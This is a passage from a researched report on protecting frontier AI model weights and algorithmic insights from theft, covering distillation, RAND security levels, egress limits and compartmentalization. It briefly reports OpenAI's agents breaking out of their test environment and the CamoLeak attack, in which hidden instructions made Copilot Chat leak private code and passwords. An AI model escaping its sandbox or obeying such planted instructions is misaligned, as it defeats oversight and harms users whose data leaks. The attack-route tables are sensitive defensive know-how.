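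Several estimates suggest that following the leaders roughly halves China's lag. ChinaTalk puts the lag at six to seven months, and at thirteen to fourteen if Chinese companies could not follow American ones at all. IFP cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation alone could add about seven months to the US lead. These estimates are hard to reconcile unless distillation accounts for nearly all of the benefit, because ChinaTalk's figure also covers published research, leaks and other ways of following. 80,000 Hours reports that distillation closes about half the gap, but its source is IFP, so it isn't independent support. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation is equivalent to having several times as much computing power, which is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage.

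The objection is partly right. Before AI speeds up AI research, rivals can stay within several months of the frontier without stealing weights, so a theft gains them only those months. Whether that remains true afterward depends mostly on which models the leader lets other people use.

### When the best models stay inside

Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, which rivals can get from a model on sale but not from one that only the developer's staff can use. AI Frontiers argues that as models get better at AI research, companies will have more reason to keep them internal, because selling them would also speed up competitors. Anthropic's Model 2 is an early example of a model kept internal. If the models that accelerate research stay internal, rivals can distill only the weaker models on sale, and a rival that wants to reach the frontier quickly has to steal.

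A distilled copy is also usually weaker than the original. Epoch AI compared versions of other models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a copy with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Developers with few chips may have to use smaller models, so they get less out of distillation. Someone who steals the weights gets the full model, including everything it learned through reinforcement learning.

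The leader can also make distillation harder while it is happening. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the measures in CISA's advisory, including watching for accounts that run day and night, altering answers, and quietly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model. These measures don't work against someone with a stolen copy, who can query it without the developer knowing.

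But companies need revenue, so they may sell the models that speed up research, and a rival could then use them directly. The advisory reports that MiniMax has already used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write and revise its own software. If a rival used the models this way, its multiplier would not stay at 1, and the worked example would overstate how fast the lead grows. If the multiplier rose to 2, the lead after a year would be 6 + (3 − 2) × 12 = 18 months instead of 30, so a theft would still do harm, but less than in the example.

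Keeping a model internal does not keep its outputs secret if the company stores them insecurely. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 16 gigabytes of text, less than a hundredth of the two terabytes that Dean assumes for a frontier model's weights. An intruder who could not move the weights unnoticed might still steal a large archive of an internal model's research work and train another model on it. Leaked know-how could also help a rival.

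Keeping a model that speeds up AI research secret makes its weights a more attractive target, because stealing them becomes the quickest way for a rival to get such a model once it can neither buy nor distil it. IFP expects that if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research, foreign adversaries will probably make stealing its weights a priority, so they can use it to automate the training of their own models.

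### Harms that do not depend on a race

Whether it is bad for rivals to catch up depends partly on what the leader would do with its lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a lead as time that democracies can use to slow down, and argues that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. IFP warns that a large lead is also risky, because a company whose internal models were far ahead of everyone else's could gain too much power. Someone who worries more about that than about China might not want the leader to have the 30-month lead in the example.

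Theft is a poor remedy for this because it gives the model to whoever is best at stealing, and it does harm even if nobody is racing. The stolen model runs without its developer's safeguards. Distillation can have a similar effect. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* warns that models distilled from Western ones may lose the originals' guardrails, and reports that Chinese military and public security bodies are using some of these distilled models. A stolen research model could also help the thief train away its refusals and build specialised versions that the original developer never tested.

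A theft also leaves defenders less time. IFP expects models as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which brought a jump in hacking ability, to be widely available to Chinese organisations by the end of 2026. Until then, companies and governments can use the American models to find and fix weaknesses in their software. If someone had stolen Mythos when Anthropic finished training it, the thief could have begun attacking those weaknesses almost at once. In IFP's most worrying scenarios, jumps of this size come every week or even every day, which would leave defenders little time even without a theft.

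Finally, if a developer discovers after a theft that its model behaves dangerously, it can fix its own version but not the stolen copy. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, the company could find out what had happened and restrict its own models. A thief running the same models might not notice a breakout, and would have good reason not to report it.

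## Protecting model weights

To steal model weights, a thief has to reach a copy, read it, and move a very large file elsewhere before anyone stops the transfer. A company can make each of these steps harder. It also has an advantage that it lacks with most secrets, because hardly anyone needs to see the weights themselves. Customers and most staff need only the model's answers, and most of the stronger protections let them get those answers without being able to copy the weights.

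### How a thief could reach the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report, including national security officials, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and from published cases, it drew up its 38 attack routes, which fall into nine groups. An attacker can:

- run unauthorised code on the company's machines, usually through a software flaw;
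- log in with stolen or guessed credentials;
- break the access control system itself;
- go around that system, for example through a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the weights;
- exploit something specific to AI, such as a flaw in machine learning software or the chance to rebuild a model from its answers;
- get data out of a disconnected network, or pick up signals that leak from equipment;
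- enter a building to plant a device or steal hardware or, at the extreme, seize the site by force;
- compromise a supplier of software, equipment or services;
- bribe, threaten or plant an employee.

Attackers have used most of these routes against real organisations. A breach at the password company LastPass, for instance, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

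In the experts' scores, a 1 means that a single operation using a given route has up to a 20 percent chance of succeeding against an average technology company with only SL1 security. A 5 means the chance is more than 80 percent.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
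| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Exploiting a code flaw in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Using a deliberate backdoor in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A high score means the attacker can probably take that step. Most thefts need several steps, so the scores are not chances of getting the weights. Still, a hobbyist has roughly an even chance of tricking someone at such a company into giving up useful access. The experts thought getting a spy hired was unlikely to work for anyone below OC4, but very likely to work for the most capable states. In one part of its report, RAND counts eight routes that only states can use, and in another it counts about a dozen.

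The scores are least certain for states, the attackers who would care most about a model that speeds up research. As with the security levels, the experts disagreed most about what states can do, and they also disagreed about spying, break-ins and suppliers. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so scores based on public cases may be too low.

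### SL2: knowing where every copy is

At SL2, the level meant to stop lone professional hackers, a company keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them, stores the keys in a separate system and logs everyone who accesses the weights. It also finds and controls every copy on its network. Not all companies were doing this yet in 2025. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, said in the talk *Security* that researchers at AI companies still sometimes kept weights on their laptops.

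SL2 is a small burden on daily work. Staff log in with a physical security key, install updates within a week and take part in phishing drills. According to RAND's later report on algorithmic insights, measures at the lower levels are close to industry best practice, and most frontier developers might already follow them. SL2 allows the whole development team to have access to the weights, and it does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

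### SL3: using the weights without reading them

SL3 adds protection against crime syndicates and insiders. RAND's main requirement is that even authorised staff cannot simply read the weights. RAND offers three ways for people to work with the weights.

The most restrictive form of access to model weights is a set of functions that the security team has checked. Customers send text and get text back. Researchers who fine-tune a model can run data through it and send corrections back without seeing the weights in between. Checking these functions is hard because one that looks harmless can leak the whole model if it is called often enough. For example, if a function returns any single weight on request, a program can call it repeatedly to collect them all.

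Researchers who need more freedom can run any code on a server that lets very little data out, such as 400 kilobytes an hour. Those who need complete freedom can work on a network with no outside connection, in a sealed room where they may not carry any electronics in or out. RAND suggests allowing no more than 100 people to use the limited server, 50 to use the sealed network, and 20 to make copies of the weights.

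SL3 affects everyday work much more than SL2 does. Two people have to approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they happen, which can cause long delays. The company checks every employee's background, screens people with access to the weights every six months, and trains everyone to report worrying behaviour. Such reports could catch some thieves early. In a US Defense Department study of people convicted of taking secrets from their employer, in almost 40 percent of cases others had noticed something concerning before the arrest.

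Measures against insiders also work against outsiders, since a hacker who takes over a researcher's account gets the researcher's access. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND also calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, each able to protect the weights if the other fails completely. The number rises to four at SL4 and eight at SL5 because stronger attackers have more zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

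### SL4: relying on hardware

SL4 is meant to withstand routine state operations. These attackers may have so many zero-days that RAND no longer trusts software at the most critical points. The company keeps the weights in a physically separate setup, which can be one machine or a whole data centre. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and every connection passes through simple chips that cannot run arbitrary code. Logs travel over a one-way link, so an intruder cannot edit them. Any change to the code that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours before it can be approved. Otherwise, someone who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

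SL4 also introduces confidential computing, which protects the weights while the model runs. Ordinary encryption protects them on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone who can read its memory at that moment can copy them. With confidential computing, the model runs in a sealed area of the chip. The chip creates the decryption key inside that area and never releases it. The sealed area runs only code that the company has checked and signed, and that code can output only the model's answers. Even someone who controls the rest of the machine, such as the owner of the data centre, should see only encrypted weights.

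RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. In mid-2024, however, it was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against physical attacks. Confidential computing also does not help if the signed code has a flaw that leaks the weights.

SL4 puts a much heavier burden on staff and the business. Nobody can bring a phone near the machines, and even two people together need further approval to reach them. People with direct access go through a programme like the one the US uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. The security team has about 100 people and can veto product decisions. Only software that has passed a review can run, and popular machine learning platforms would probably fail because they depend on so much outside code. The company would have to do a great deal of work to secure them or build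 its own.

### SL5: cutting the connection

SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND proposes a completely isolated network for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. Data would rarely leave this network, several people would have to approve each transfer, and the total could not exceed 50 gigabytes a month.

A company cannot serve customers from a disconnected network, so RAND proposes a device for serving them. It would resemble a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. The AI version would store the weights, run the model on users' queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but would have no function for outputting the weights. RAND knew of no such device. It also did not resolve how many of these devices could work together, or how to stop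 someone from reconstructing the weights from the devices' outputs. A year later, Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether a company could keep running its models for users at SL5.

Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. Staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden devices. All hardware and software comes from the company or a few extremely trusted suppliers. Engineers cannot plug in an outside device to fix a fault, even if the service stays down. They also cannot recover data if they lose the key that protects it.

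### How much an egress limit slows a thief

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It works for model weights because they are so large. Suppose that the weights take up 2 terabytes and a thief has 60 days to get them out:

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ (60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 0.39 megabytes per second

If the company caps outgoing data below 0.39 megabytes per second, stealing the whole weights file over the network takes more than 60 days, which gives the company more time to notice and stop the theft. But that is only about the rate of one video stream, so a cap has to be very low to be useful.

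A thief may not need the whole file. Many models store each weight in 16 bits but still perform decently with 4, which would shrink a 2-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist of parts that each handle only some of the work, and RAND warns that stealing perhaps a quarter of the weights might be enough to get dangerous capabilities. The table shows how long each theft would take if the thief could use the entire allowance.

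| Limit on outgoing data | Whole model (2 TB) | Compressed model (500 GB) | A quarter of the compressed model (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 MB per second | 60 days | 15 days | 4 days |
| 50 GB per month (RAND's SL5 figure) | 3.3 years | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| 5% of 2 TB per year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 1% of 2 TB per year (SL3) | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years |

RAND's limits cover different things at different levels, though they seem to get looser as the level rises. The SL3 limit applies only to servers where researchers can run their own code, while the SL4 limit applies to everything that leaves the protected setup. At SL5, people also review each transfer, so a thief could not simply use up the 50 gigabytes.

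To allow for compression and partial theft, RAND recommends setting the limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. Its SL3 example is looser, allowing up to 50 researchers 1 gigabyte a month each. That adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, more than the whole compressed model. One dishonest researcher would need over 40 years to take the compressed model, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months.

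Serving customers makes it hard to keep a low limit on outgoing data. A model that writes 50 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes per token, sends out 200 bytes a second for each conversation. The SL4 limit for a 2-terabyte model is about 3,200 bytes a second, enough for 16 conversations at once. Compressing the text would allow several times as many, but not thousands. A site that handles 10,000 conversations at once sends out about 2 megabytes a second, and an intruder who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers could get all 2 terabytes out in 12 days. The company could split its service into many small setups with separate limits, but an intruder who got into several could take a different piece of the model from each.

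RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that barely affects legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it. Judging by the arithmetic, either side could be right, depending on whether the machines also serve customers.

Limits on network egress don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, and 2 terabytes of weights fits on a single ordinary drive. A company therefore also needs guards, device bans, and encryption that makes a stolen disk useless without the key. Egress limits also do almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, which may take up only a few kilobytes.

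### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's controls for protecting model weights. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule it out. Its main concern was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

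Anthropic added more than 100 new controls. To access the weights, an employee must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Employees' computers run only approved software. About 5.2 percent of staff worked on security or related jobs, near the low end of the 5 to 10 percent expected under the standard.

The company described its egress limits as preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. To set them up, it had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also made suspicious transfers easier to detect. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, and thought it might eventually have to move the weights to disconnected networks. It said it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

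The standard does not cover attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with state-level resources. Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4, it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state has compromised them.

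"Sophisticated" here means anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, regardless of skill. The standard still covers other employees, but they are the least able to steal the weights. RAND's SL3, by contrast, includes protection against a senior member of the research team.

The change mattered because the policy had committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

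### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic probably did not meet its ASL-3 security standard. The standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, the company's own team could walk up to the machines and copy the weights from memory. Habryka thought that most of the protections needed to prevent this were not yet standard in data centres.

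Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, but that he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later said the May amendment addressed the concern. A second Anthropic employee said "insider" could include people with authorised access at a partner company. This employee also thought the main concern with models at the time was individual terrorists or small groups. In the employee's view, theft by a partner's executives added little to that risk, but might add more with more capable models.

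Habryka answered that nobody outside Anthropic understood "insider" in this way, and that this definition could exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard when readers would expect 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access. The employee later added that the standard does cover partners' staff who can reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights, and that, to the employee's knowledge, Anthropic was highly protected against them.

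The remaining disagreement is over whether a cloud provider's own staff could get the weights out. Outsiders cannot settle that without details that Anthropic keeps secret. The immediate danger may have been small. Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think trying to take the weights was worth the risk in the following year, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. But a model that speeds up AI research would be a much more tempting target for a cloud provider that also builds its own models. Confidential computing that withstands physical attacks would remove most of the problem, because Anthropic would no longer have to trust the owner of the machines.

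### Where security gets in the way of research

Guards, encrypted disks and careful purchasing cost money but barely affect researchers' daily work. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that slow people down. Those measures will be the hardest to maintain once AI systems speed up research, because thousands of AI agents may need constant access to the newest model along with the human staff.

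Many of those agents only need the model's answers. An agent that writes code or analyses results can use the same kind of text connection as a customer. An agent working inside the protected network only has to send out its finished results, so a tight egress limit need not slow it down. Even 1 gigabyte a month holds about 250 million tokens of text, far more than a researcher could read. A disconnected network is more of a problem, because agents often look things up online or download software. The company would have to keep checked copies of whatever they need inside the network.

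Research on the model itself is harder to reconcile with strong security. People who study how a model works internally, or who debug its training, often need to examine the weights. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for these tasks, give full access to the weights and so do not fit any of its three options for SL3. Confidential computing is also difficult to use for this research because the chip runs only signed code, and researchers may change their code many times a day. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give its researchers easy-to-use tools that do not need direct access to the weights. How much SL3 and SL4 slow research will depend largely on how well such tools work.

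Approval by a second person also becomes impractical when there are many agents. If 1,000 agents each make one sensitive request a day and each request takes five minutes to review, the company needs more than 80 hours of review a day, or about ten full-time staff. With ten requests per agent, it needs about a hundred. AI systems could do the reviewing instead, and by May 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes. But a model reviewing work by another copy of itself may miss the same problems the other copy missed.

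RAND sets limits on the number of people with access but doesn't specify how to count agents. If a researcher with access runs 100 agents from one account, the official count stays the same, but far more code runs with that researcher's permissions. Thiergart argues that companies should treat AI systems as a new kind of insider threat. A company could give most agents only the text connection and individually approve the few that need more access.

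Thiergart also thinks companies cannot simply copy the US government's methods for protecting secrets. Dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, security clearances take too long, and many of the technical staff are not US citizens. Thiergart would rather adapt government methods where possible and develop new ones where it is not.

Companies can avoid part of the conflict by using separate systems for research and for serving customers. A model that only staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, needs no connection to customers, so the company can put it on a network with a much lower egress limit. But if the company later sells access to that model, it will need a way to serve customers without weakening the protection around the weights.

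## Protecting algorithmic insights

The defences around model weights rely on the weights being one very large file that hardly anyone needs to read. Algorithmic insights, by contrast, are small, and the people who work with them have to understand them. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, so a company that secures only the code can still leak the recipe through the document or the developers.

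### A kilobyte and two terabytes

Dean compares two terabytes of weights with a kilobyte of key ideas. A kilobyte is about 170 words of English, which a researcher could say aloud in a little over a minute or a visitor could photograph on a screen.

An egress limit cannot stop the theft of an algorithmic insight that fits in a kilobyte. Even under RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, a kilobyte can leave in about a twentieth of a second. To make the theft take 60 days, the company would have to cap all outgoing data at about 17 bytes a day, or roughly three words.

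Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their experts thought some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

An insight that every engineer needs can leak through more people than one that only five share. Some insights are also visible from outside the company. For example, once a company sells a model that reasons before it answers, rivals know that such models work and can look for the method. Other insights, such as a subtle training trick, may leave no obvious sign in the finished model. An insight needs protection only until someone else discovers it or a better method replaces it.

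### What a year of insights is worth

The historical pace of algorithmic progress gives a rough estimate of what stolen insights are worth. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a year of insights makes the same chips go about 2.8 times as far, so a thief with $1 billion of chips who stole a year of insights would gain the effect of another $1.8 billion of chips. A month of insights, which Dean thinks fits in ten kilobytes (a few pages of text), would make the chips go about 9 percent further (2^(1/8) ≈ 1.09), which is worth about $90 million of chips to the same thief.

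The rate is uncertain even for those years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an estimate of 8.4 months, based on 231 language models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Newer estimates of the rate are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the falling price of running open models.

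The highest estimate, about 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. The estimate tracks the least compute anyone has yet needed to reach a given score, and it depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability.

| Estimate | Compute needed halves every | Yearly gain | Chips a thief with $1 billion of them would otherwise have to buy |
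|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, 2012 to 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | $1.8 billion |
| Slow end of its interval | 14.3 months | 1.8-fold | $0.8 billion |
| Fast end of its interval | 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | $5.3 billion |
| Newer estimate, 2025 | 4.6 months | 6-fold | $5 billion |
| MIRI's estimate | 2 months | 60-fold | $59 billion |

A real theft would probably be worth less than these amounts, because the thief will already know some of the year's insights from published papers or its own research. If those account for half of the halvings, the historical gain from stealing the rest falls from 2.8-fold to about 1.7-fold.

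*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that growth in compute drives most progress at the frontier, and that techniques specific to one developer add only modest gains. But it also finds that a meaningful share of efficiency gains is proprietary. Those gains would be most useful to a thief who is short of chips.

A small cluster may benefit less from the same techniques than a large one. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many of the measured gains may come from growth in compute rather than a long series of new ideas. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of the improvement comes from better data. If so, someone who steals a method may still lack the data.

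A year's insights become more valuable as research speeds up. If AI systems doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given result would halve every four months instead of every eight, and a year of insights would make the same chips eight times as effective. A thief with $1 billion of chips would gain the equivalent of another $7 billion of chips, compared with $1.8 billion at the old pace. Stolen insights would also go out of date twice as fast, so a thief would gain more from a spy who can report every month than from a single break-in.

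### What worried RAND's experts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026, but most of the expert evidence dates from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts took part in person and ten more contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for real cases.

Participants judged which attacks were feasible for each attacker class and which defences would work. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into a five-point scale and compared the attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences. They then adjusted the security levels that the comparison showed to be too weak or too strong.

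The group included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human spying, but only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. It was therefore better placed to judge how attackers might get in than how much a restriction would slow down a research team. The appendix cited for the full scores does not contain them, so outsiders can't check how feasible the experts thought each attack was.

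The study lists 44 attack routes in the same nine groups as the 2024 report on weights. Thirty-eight of the routes come from that report. The six new ones mostly reflect how easily people can pass on an idea:

- learning secrets from former employees;
- drawing them out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- planting a camera or microphone inside;
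- looking over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning training data so that a model later collects or leaks secrets.

Some ways of stealing information need very little skill. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers got sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts just by looking around. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Others are more exotic. In 2014, researchers at MIT recovered intelligible speech from a high-speed video of a crisp packet vibrating as people talked.

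The experts rated several routes as highly feasible for every attacker class, including amateurs: exposed passwords and keys, misconfigured systems, tricking staff into giving access, former employees, and tampering with open-source software. These routes work mainly because defenders make mistakes and have weak processes. The experts rated hardware tampering as much harder for the two weakest classes. An amateur who gets in may not recognise the kilobyte of data that matters, but could sell the whole archive to someone who does.

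The experts worried most about human spying and careless talk. In April 2025, Dean similarly thought that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important insights from a leading American company.

The experts broadly agreed on the need to divide up information, the importance of staff security, and what ISL1 and ISL2 should contain. They disagreed about physical protection. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproof rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential for protection against states. The experts generally accepted that measures that slow research would improve security and be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost.

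### From ISL1 to ISL5

Each insight security level includes everything in the levels below it. It also includes the matching level for weights, because someone who steals the weights can learn some of the techniques behind them. A company can still protect its weights more strongly than its insights, for instance with SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the insights.

| Level | Main additions for insights | Effect on daily work |
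|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Internal test models kept off the public internet; monitoring software on important computers; confidentiality agreements that cover insights | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Encrypted disks; access by job role; sharing only with teams that need the information; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels; formal compartments; insider-threat programme; segmented networks; no personal devices or USB drives | Noticeable |
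| ISL4 | Disconnected networks; shielded and soundproof rooms; two-person access; limits on travel, remote work and publication | Severe |
| ISL5 | Isolated sites; government-style clearance; one top compartment per person; no remote work | Security comes before convenience, even during a breakdown |

ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly routine security. At ISL3, the company labels documents by sensitivity and enforces the labels with software that, for example, blocks copying a restricted file to an unapproved cloud service. It splits the network into segments so that an intruder can't move freely between them. Its insider-threat programme screens new staff and tracks each account's normal activity, so that it can flag someone who suddenly opens far more files than usual. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare this level to what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

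At ISL4, employees need approval for international travel and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews their papers and social media posts when these might touch on sensitive work, and searches people as they leave secure areas. It requires staff in powerful positions to take holidays so that whoever fills in for them can notice any misuse. It can also give different people slightly different versions of a training recipe, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source.

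At ISL5, the most sensitive work takes place at sites built to the US government's physical security standards for its most sensitive intelligence. Staff must not discuss the work anywhere else, and the company may require them to live on site. It also uses separate suppliers for different compartments, so that one compromised supplier does not endanger them all. Only people with clearance from a single country, such as the United States, can see the most sensitive insights. At an American company, that would exclude the many researchers who are not US citizens.

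### One question between two teams

Compartmentalization means dividing information, staff and systems so that people can access only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary company where one team has found a way to train models with much less compute. Dr. Chen, whose team chooses training data, needs to know how the new method's efficiency depends on the data.

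Before the company introduces compartments, a researcher asks a colleague on Slack about an algorithmic insight. The colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into her laptop or the account of someone in that channel gets an insight that could save hundreds of millions of dollars of compute. The company also has no record of who read it.

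After the company reaches ISL3, each team has its own compartment with a code name and a list of authorised people. A member of the training team answers Dr. Chen's question in a summary that doesn't describe the recipe. The summary travels through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because nobody has sent anything between those two compartments before. An intruder on the systems of Dr. Chen's team can now steal the summary but not the recipe.

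At ISL4, two people on the training team have to approve the transfer, the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Dr. Chen's copy, and each compartment has its own encryption keys. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the training team. Her request goes through administrators who can't see the technical content, and two people together hand her the answer on a physical storage device.

Compartments limit how much one dishonest person can leak, but they don't make a leak less likely. Suppose that 100 people each know all of a company's secrets and that each has a 0.5 percent chance of being a spy or under an adversary's control. That is about the rate Dean assumes for American companies, roughly in line with the share of spies among key staff in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

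1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39 percent

If the company divides the same people into five compartments of 20, the chance that something leaks is still 39 percent, but the chance that all five leak is less than 1 in 100,000. This calculation overstates the benefit of compartments, because a state that recruits one spy will try to recruit more. It also assumes that nobody belongs to more than one compartment, but someone has to lead the whole research programme.

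### The cost of secrecy

The ISL3 process protects the recipe, but Dr. Chen can't easily ask a follow-up question, and the summary may leave out details she needs. Compartments also hide failed experiments from other teams. RAND's experts counted knowing what does not work as an insight, and a team without that knowledge may use scarce compute to repeat those experiments.

In the earlier worked example, the leader has a progress multiplier of 3 and is 30 months ahead after a year. If compartments slowed its research by 10 percent, it would lose 3.6 months of progress over that year. That slowdown is worth accepting if compartments reduce the chance of losing the whole lead by more than roughly 12 percentage points. Stolen insights would probably shrink the lead less than stolen weights would. If they only halved it, compartments would have to reduce the chance of theft by more than roughly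 24 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much compartments slow AI research, so the 10 percent is only an assumption.

Secrecy can also hinder safety work. RAND's example of a valuable insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training models on people's judgements of their answers. Anyone who stole it before publication could have made their own models both more useful and better at doing what people want. If its inventors had kept it secret, other developers might have had less controllable models for longer. Many insights could improve both capability and safety, so a company can't always share the safety benefits without helping its competitors. Compartmentalizing information within the company can also prevent safety researchers from seeing enough of a system to understand its risks.

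Outside reviewers face the same difficulty. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of its acceleration may have been good security, but they made it harder for the public to check whether the company had reached the onset. Reviewers could see the evidence under a confidentiality agreement without publishing it. ISL5 would make that difficult because it restricts the most sensitive insights to people with clearance from one country. A reviewer assessing a whole research programme may also need access to several compartments.

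Compartments don't stop staff from taking what they know to a competitor. Dean estimated in 2025 that around 1,000 employees at a leading company had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. The company can recover a departing researcher's laptop, cancel their accounts and remind them of their confidentiality agreement, but it can't make them forget the insights. They may not realise that something they consider ordinary professional knowledge is a trade secret. Compartments do limit how much each person can take, and that knowledge goes out of date faster as research speeds up.

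Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not decide which insights deserve protection, or whether it is better for society to share them. They note that wider access to a technique for medical reasoning has very different consequences from wider access to one that makes weapons easier to build. A company could reserve ISL4 or ISL5 for a few insights and leave most of its research under looser rules, which would interfere less with research and outside scrutiny. But the company may not recognise an important idea until many of its researchers already know it.

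### When AI agents do the research

If AI systems take over much of the research, fewer people need to know the details. Dean expected about 2,000 employees of the leading American company to have access to a significant part of each month's most important insights through 2026. In the scenario, that number falls to 200 as AI systems automate much of the research, and then to about 100 by the end of 2027. If each person still has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking, the drop from 2,000 people to 100 reduces the chance of at least one leaker from almost certain to 39 percent. This forecast depends on research being much closer to full automation than it has to be when AI systems start to accelerate it.

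Agents are also easier to compartmentalize than people. A company can give an agent only the files it needs for one task and delete its working memory afterwards. The agent won't take a job at a competitor or talk about its work at a conference.

But an agent can reveal secrets in ways a person would not. Coding assistants often have access to more of a company's code than any one employee does, so someone without permission to open a file might learn its contents by asking the assistant. Attackers can exploit this access too. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak, in which hidden instructions made GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and passwords from private projects. ISL4 bans assistants that send data to outside vendors, but an AI company's own assistant can still carry information from one compartment to another.

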